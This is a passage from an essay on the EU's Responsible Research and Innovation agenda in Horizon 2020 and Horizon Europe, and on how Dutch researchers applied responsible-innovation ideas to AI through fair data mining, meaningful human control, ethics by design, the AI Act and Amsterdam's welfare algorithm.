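From spring 2014 to the end of 2015, Rip chaired the group that advised the Commission on the Science with and for Society part of Horizon 2020. The group had eight specialists and 20 people from the advisory groups for other parts of Horizon 2020. Its members kept complaining that they did not know what RRI was. Rip compared RRI to the emperor in "The Emperor's New Clothes" and wondered whether there was an emperor at all.

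He also gave the best reply, arguing that a loose term can bring people together if each of them gives it a definite meaning where they work. MVI was one of his examples. If funders and universities act on the term, their new habits may outlast it. This approach works for a national funder, which can define the term in its own calls, but less well for a €77 billion programme, where assessors in medicine, energy and computing have to score thousands of applications by the same standard. The advisers had trouble because the Commission had several definitions, including the one from 2013, and had not settled on any of them.

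Blok and Lemmens objected in 2015 that the debate assumes innovation is technological and commercial. Their objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. The assumption makes it hard to conclude that people should solve a problem without a new product, or leave a technology alone. Von Schomberg's phrase "marketable products" and the 2013 group's argument that ethics pays both fit their description. Horizon 2020 was based partly on the EU's treaty powers over industry, so its funding had some commercial purpose.

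Van den Hoven's group had a partial answer. It listed "unattended fields", including neglected diseases and poverty, where companies see too little profit to invest, and it wanted governments to use their purchasing power to reward responsible products. Van den Hoven also counts new laws and institutions as innovation. But the group described even the unattended fields partly as missed business opportunities, and its example of success was the rules that give companies exclusive rights to sell drugs for rare diseases. The group's answer shows that RRI can direct effort towards problems the market neglects, but it gives much less reason to think that RRI could lead anyone to decide against a profitable product.

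### Horizon Europe and the programme from 2028

NewHoRRIzon's researchers wanted the weakness they had found to be corrected in Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027. They asked the Commission to require every applicant to answer RRI questions, to include RRI in the evaluation criteria or put RRI experts on the panels, and to set up a centre of expertise.

Horizon Europe dropped Science with and for Society as a separate part of the programme. References to RRI and ethics review remained, including ethics review for AI projects, but RRI lost its own budget heading, which had been its clearest gain in Horizon 2020. Much of the work on citizen participation and open access could continue without the RRI label, as Rip had predicted. The design requirement had less support without it, because it had never been one of the RRI keys.

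In 2025 the Commission proposed the next programme, for 2028 to 2034, again under the name Horizon Europe. The proposal would double the budget to €175 billion, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Horizon Europe 2028*. UKRO's *European Commission publishes budget proposal for 2028-2034* notes that competitiveness and strategic autonomy, meaning less dependence on other powers, had by then become central to EU policy. Society still appears in the name of one part of the plan, "Competitiveness and Society".

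In a policy brief on the proposal, Simone and Lindner urge the EU to build on what it has already invested in "open and responsible research and innovation", and warn against too narrow an approach. This suggests that they do not consider RRI's place secure. In March 2026, CESAER, an association of technical universities, published its own amendments to the draft regulation. Delft had led CESAER's task force on RRI.

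Even if supporters of RRI got it mentioned in the final text, they might gain very little. Horizon 2020 included both a mention of RRI and a budget for it, but most applicants could ignore RRI because assessors did not score them on it.

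## Responsible innovation applied to artificial intelligence

Dutch work on responsible AI began well before today's chatbots. In October 2009, an early MVI project began examining how far programmers could build legal and ethical rules into data mining, the automated search for patterns in large databases, to prevent discriminatory results. Police and justice departments supplied data for the tests. The project took longer than the planned year because, according to Custers (2013) in *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, the problem was much more complicated than anyone had expected.

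If a bank predicts which customers have a high income using records from a country where men earn more than women, its predictions may still discriminate against women after it deletes each customer's sex. Custers and his colleagues deleted characteristics such as gender, ethnic background and nationality from data, and the software still found patterns that could lead to discrimination. Other details can take the place of the deleted ones. For example, if members of a minority live mostly in certain postcodes, a bank that sorts customers by postcode can exclude them without knowing which customers belong to the minority.

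Better methods keep the sensitive characteristic during training and use it to correct the model. *Techniques for discrimination-free predictive models* (2013) describes three ways to do this. Programmers can change the historical data before training, restrict the learning procedure to models that do not discriminate, or adjust the finished model. The aim in each case is to make predictions as accurate as possible but uncorrelated with, say, sex. If the bank's model rates 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women as high earners, the correction should make the two shares equal. In a test on income data, these methods greatly reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

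In terms of the moral overload argument, the bank has two obligations, and a new technique helps it come closer to meeting both without removing the conflict between them. If the women in the records do earn less, a model that ignores the gap will be wrong about some of them. The bank also has to hold sensitive data to check for discrimination, so making the model fairer means giving up some privacy. The project's lawyers accepted this. In *Responsibly Innovating Data Mining and Profiling Tools*, Custers and Schermer (2014) argue that limits on access to data increasingly fail, and that society should look instead at how organisations use the data. With the smart meter, by contrast, the best protection had been to keep the detailed readings at home.

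Kamiran, Karim and colleagues (2012), in *Classifying Socially Sensitive Data Without Discrimination*, tested such methods on real records from Statistics Netherlands, predicting who was a crime suspect. They found that an uncorrected model could make existing discrimination worse and that the corrections reduced it. The test used stored data, so it does not show that any police force changed its practice. MVI did not start this research, which TU Eindhoven traces to work by Toon Calders and his doctoral student Faisal Kamiran in 2008, but the MVI grant supported it early on and brought in lawyers.

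### When a system has a value built in

Van de Poel has proposed two conditions for a system to embody a value, which can be used to assess a bank's claim that its model is fair. The designers must have designed the system for the value, and because of that design, the system must serve the value when people use it properly. A badly made pacemaker fails the second condition, so it does not embody well-being even if its designers meant well. A bread knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

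The definition awkwardly implies that a recommender system that steadily feeds people falsehoods does not embody untruth, because nobody designed it to mislead. Van de Poel answers that once a harm keeps recurring, the designers have a duty to redesign the system and can no longer excuse the harm as unintended. This seems right, but it gives a company an incentive not to look for harms. The 2013 expert group's principle that people can be responsible for what they ought to have known would reduce that incentive.

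A system that learns can also lose a value that its designers built in. The bank may correct its model, retrain it on a year of new loan records and find the old gap again. Van de Poel therefore wants people to monitor AI systems after release and keep redesigning them. He counts the staff who use the software and the rules they follow as parts of the AI system, so the fix may be a new rule, such as a second review of every refused application, rather than a change to the model.

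### Control over a machine that acts by itself

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners endorsed it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They started from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Applied to machines, the theory gives two necessary conditions:

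- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

In 2016 a driver died when his car, driving itself, mistook a white truck for sky. The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the reason everyone concerned had for it to brake. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on what people knew. Suppose the engineers knew about the weakness but assumed that the driver would be watching the road, while the driver knew that he was responsible but trusted the car too much. Each would then have had only half of the understanding that tracing requires one person to have. Santoni de Sio and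 van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commander who uses it.

Having a person at the wheel is therefore not enough, just as it is not enough for a soldier to press a button whenever a light comes on. To remedy this, carmakers can improve the recognition software, road authorities can give automated cars their own lanes, and licensing bodies can teach drivers what the system cannot do.

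People can have control in this sense and still use a system wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is plainly guilty, yet has the weapon under meaningful human control. The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car should track traffic law and some unwritten conventions, but not a driver's personal interpretation of them. A city and its welfare applicants may disagree about which reasons are relevant to a system that ranks the applicants, and an engineer cannot determine from the theory which side to take.

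### From Delft and Twente to Brussels

Van den Hoven had a direct route into EU policy through the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the Commission. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) names him as the sole rapporteur of the group's statement on AI, published that March, and calls the statement the cornerstone of the EU guidelines then in preparation. His influence as rapporteur had limits, since the EGE (2018) presented the statement as the collective opinion of its 15 members, not as the Commission's position.

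The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018 and the final version in 2019. The final version sets out the principles of respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group's members included Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe, who had both worked at Delft, and Charlotte Stix, a doctoral candidate in philosophy and ethics at Eindhoven, coordinated it for the Commission. Companies, trade unions and academics from across Europe were also represented, and similar lists of principles were circulating elsewhere, so the Dutch contribution is hard to measure. Stix (2021) argues in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that such principles need mechanisms for putting them into practice.

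In two projects, SIENNA and SHERPA, Philip Brey of the University of Twente and Brandt Dainow developed ethics by design, a procedure that assigns ethical tasks to each stage of building an AI system. Science with and for Society, the part of the EU's Horizon 2020 programme that had also funded RRI, funded both projects. This work is the clearest link between EU funding for responsible innovation and EU advice on AI.

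*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) sets out the procedure as guidance requested by the Commission. It uses "MUST" in capitals throughout, but it is not official EU policy and Horizon Europe applicants do not have to follow it. The ethics review of AI projects is compulsory, and ethics by design is one recommended way to prepare for it. Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021) tested training materials on the method with researchers and Commission staff. The method has also spread beyond research funding. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) takes its definition of ethics by design from Dainow and Brey's guidance.

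### One requirement from start to finish

The full method has 63 tasks in six stages. Dainow and Brey require, for instance, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. For a chatbot, the work might look like this:

| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Checks that the product does not depend on passing for a human |
| Requirements | Adds "users know that this is an AI system" to the specification and plans time and staff for it |
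| High-level design | Examines every feature for anything that could mislead users, and designs a notice |
| Data | Checks whether the example conversations would teach the chatbot to pose as a person |
| Development | Builds the notice and documents the choices made |
| Testing | Finds out whether real users understood what they were talking to, and treats a failure as a bug |

Brey and Dainow work through the example for four of the stages. The entries for objectives and data apply the general tasks they set for those two stages.

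The table shows why engineers might like the method, since they don't have to debate the nature of deception and a tester can tell whether the requirement has been met. The team can also abandon a project at the first stage if its purpose conflicts with the values.

Fairness is harder, because Brey and Dainow leave each organisation to decide what a value means for its own product. A company could choose a definition of fairness that its model already meets. They say that the method suits routine problems and that unusual ones need reflection, preferably with an ethicist. Deciding who gets a loan is routine for a bank, but people still disagree about what counts as fair in lending.

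### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some of what the guidance only recommends. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for bias and monitor the system after sale. They must also design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stop it, which comes close to the first half of the tracing condition. Some users, including public bodies, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. The Act also includes the chatbot requirement, as a duty on how companies design the system.

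The Act's preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines of the expert group, which included Dutch researchers, so the link to that group is documented. The preamble also mentions "responsible innovation" in a passage on test environments for new AI, but does not define the term or refer to RRI. Similarities between the Act and RRI are weak evidence on their own that the Act derives from RRI, because the EU already required risk management and monitoring after sale for medical devices, and the lawyers who drafted the Act took much of its structure from product safety law.

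The Act also omits some elements of RRI. It bans a few practices outright, but otherwise it does not require a company to say whether anyone needs its product. It also does not generally require companies to involve the people affected while the design can still be changed.

### Models without a fixed use

Almost all the work discussed so far assumes that designers know what their system is for. But people use the same general-purpose language model to draft contracts, write software and ask about a rash. Van de Poel's definition of an embodied value refers to proper use, and such a model has no single proper use. Its developers can still design for values that matter nearly everywhere, such as honesty about being a machine, but they cannot determine in advance what privacy requires in every hospital, school and police station that may adopt the model.

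Training causes a second difficulty, because developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies reliably, until researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. It would have passed a test of the requirement "recognises wolves" on similar photographs. In the chatbot's case, ordinary code displays the notice on the screen, so a tester can confirm that it works. But the chatbot's answer to a user who asks whether it is human comes from training, and good answers in a thousand tests do not guarantee that the next answer will be good.

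The Delft researchers anticipated much of this. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue that machine learning calls for a modified form of value sensitive design that continues throughout the system's life. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel writes that self-learning systems are harder to control than older technology and more likely to have unintended effects. He doubts that giving machines moral reasoning would help, since it could leave people with less control, and prefers careful experiments under human supervision. Such experiments are feasible for a bank's loan model but much harder for a model that a company releases to hundreds of millions of people in a week.

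Another obstacle, which RRI also faces, is that EU funding rules do not bind companies that spend their own money. Private companies build most of the leading AI models.

The most promising reply is to move the design work to the point of deployment. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records with a language model does have a definite use in mind. It can require that doctors be able to check every statement, and turn this into a specification that each sentence link to its source passage. The Delft Digital Ethics Centre, where van den Hoven is scientific director, became a World Health Organization collaborating centre on 6 March 2025 to advise on the ethics and regulation of AI in healthcare, according to 4TU.Health's *TU Delft becomes WHO Collaborating Centre on AI healthcare governance* (2025). The Delft Digital Ethics Centre's *WHO Designation Ceremony* (2025) describes a related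 centre for responsible AI in healthcare, run with Erasmus University and its hospital, Erasmus MC. The hospital link matters because a hospital has to choose a system and use it, while advice to the WHO may stay general.

But a hospital usually cannot inspect or retrain a model it rents, and the supplier may replace the model with a new version. So the hospital has to keep testing, and it needs a contract that gives it notice of changes and access to logs. A large public buyer can insist on such terms more easily than a small clinic. The AI Act helps because it applies to companies regardless of who funds them and places some duties directly on the makers of general-purpose models. Buyers can also decide against buying a model. In a Dutch handbook on non-discriminating algorithms, Tilburg University tells organisations to find out first whether they can reach their goal without an algorithm.

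Brey also led the launch of *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, a broader ten-year programme that Dutch universities began in 2020 with €17.9 million. Its researchers study how technology unsettles the concepts people use to judge it. If technology changes what "privacy" or "autonomy" means, a requirement that engineers derived from the old meaning may no longer protect what people care about, even if the system still meets it.

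### A fair algorithm in Amsterdam

There are now many published principles and procedures for responsible AI, but few measurements of their effects on working systems. One of the best tests comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that in 2025 examined Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned only totals, to comply with data protection law.

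Amsterdam had done much of what the literature on responsible AI recommends. It consulted experts, chose a model that staff could interpret and tested for bias. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers then gave some records more weight in training, which is a correction of the first Eindhoven type. The difference shrank, so by this measure the method did change the system.

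The improvement did not last in a pilot with real applications. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and it was no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city ended the project. The pilot was small, so chance may explain part of the reversal, and a result for a simple scoring model does not carry over directly to language models. But the result supports van de Poel's claim that a value built in before release can be lost afterwards, and it shows why it is useful to run a trial small enough to stop. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project before the pilot began. It objected to the city using an algorithm to select people on welfare for investigation, so correcting the training data could not have resolved its objection.
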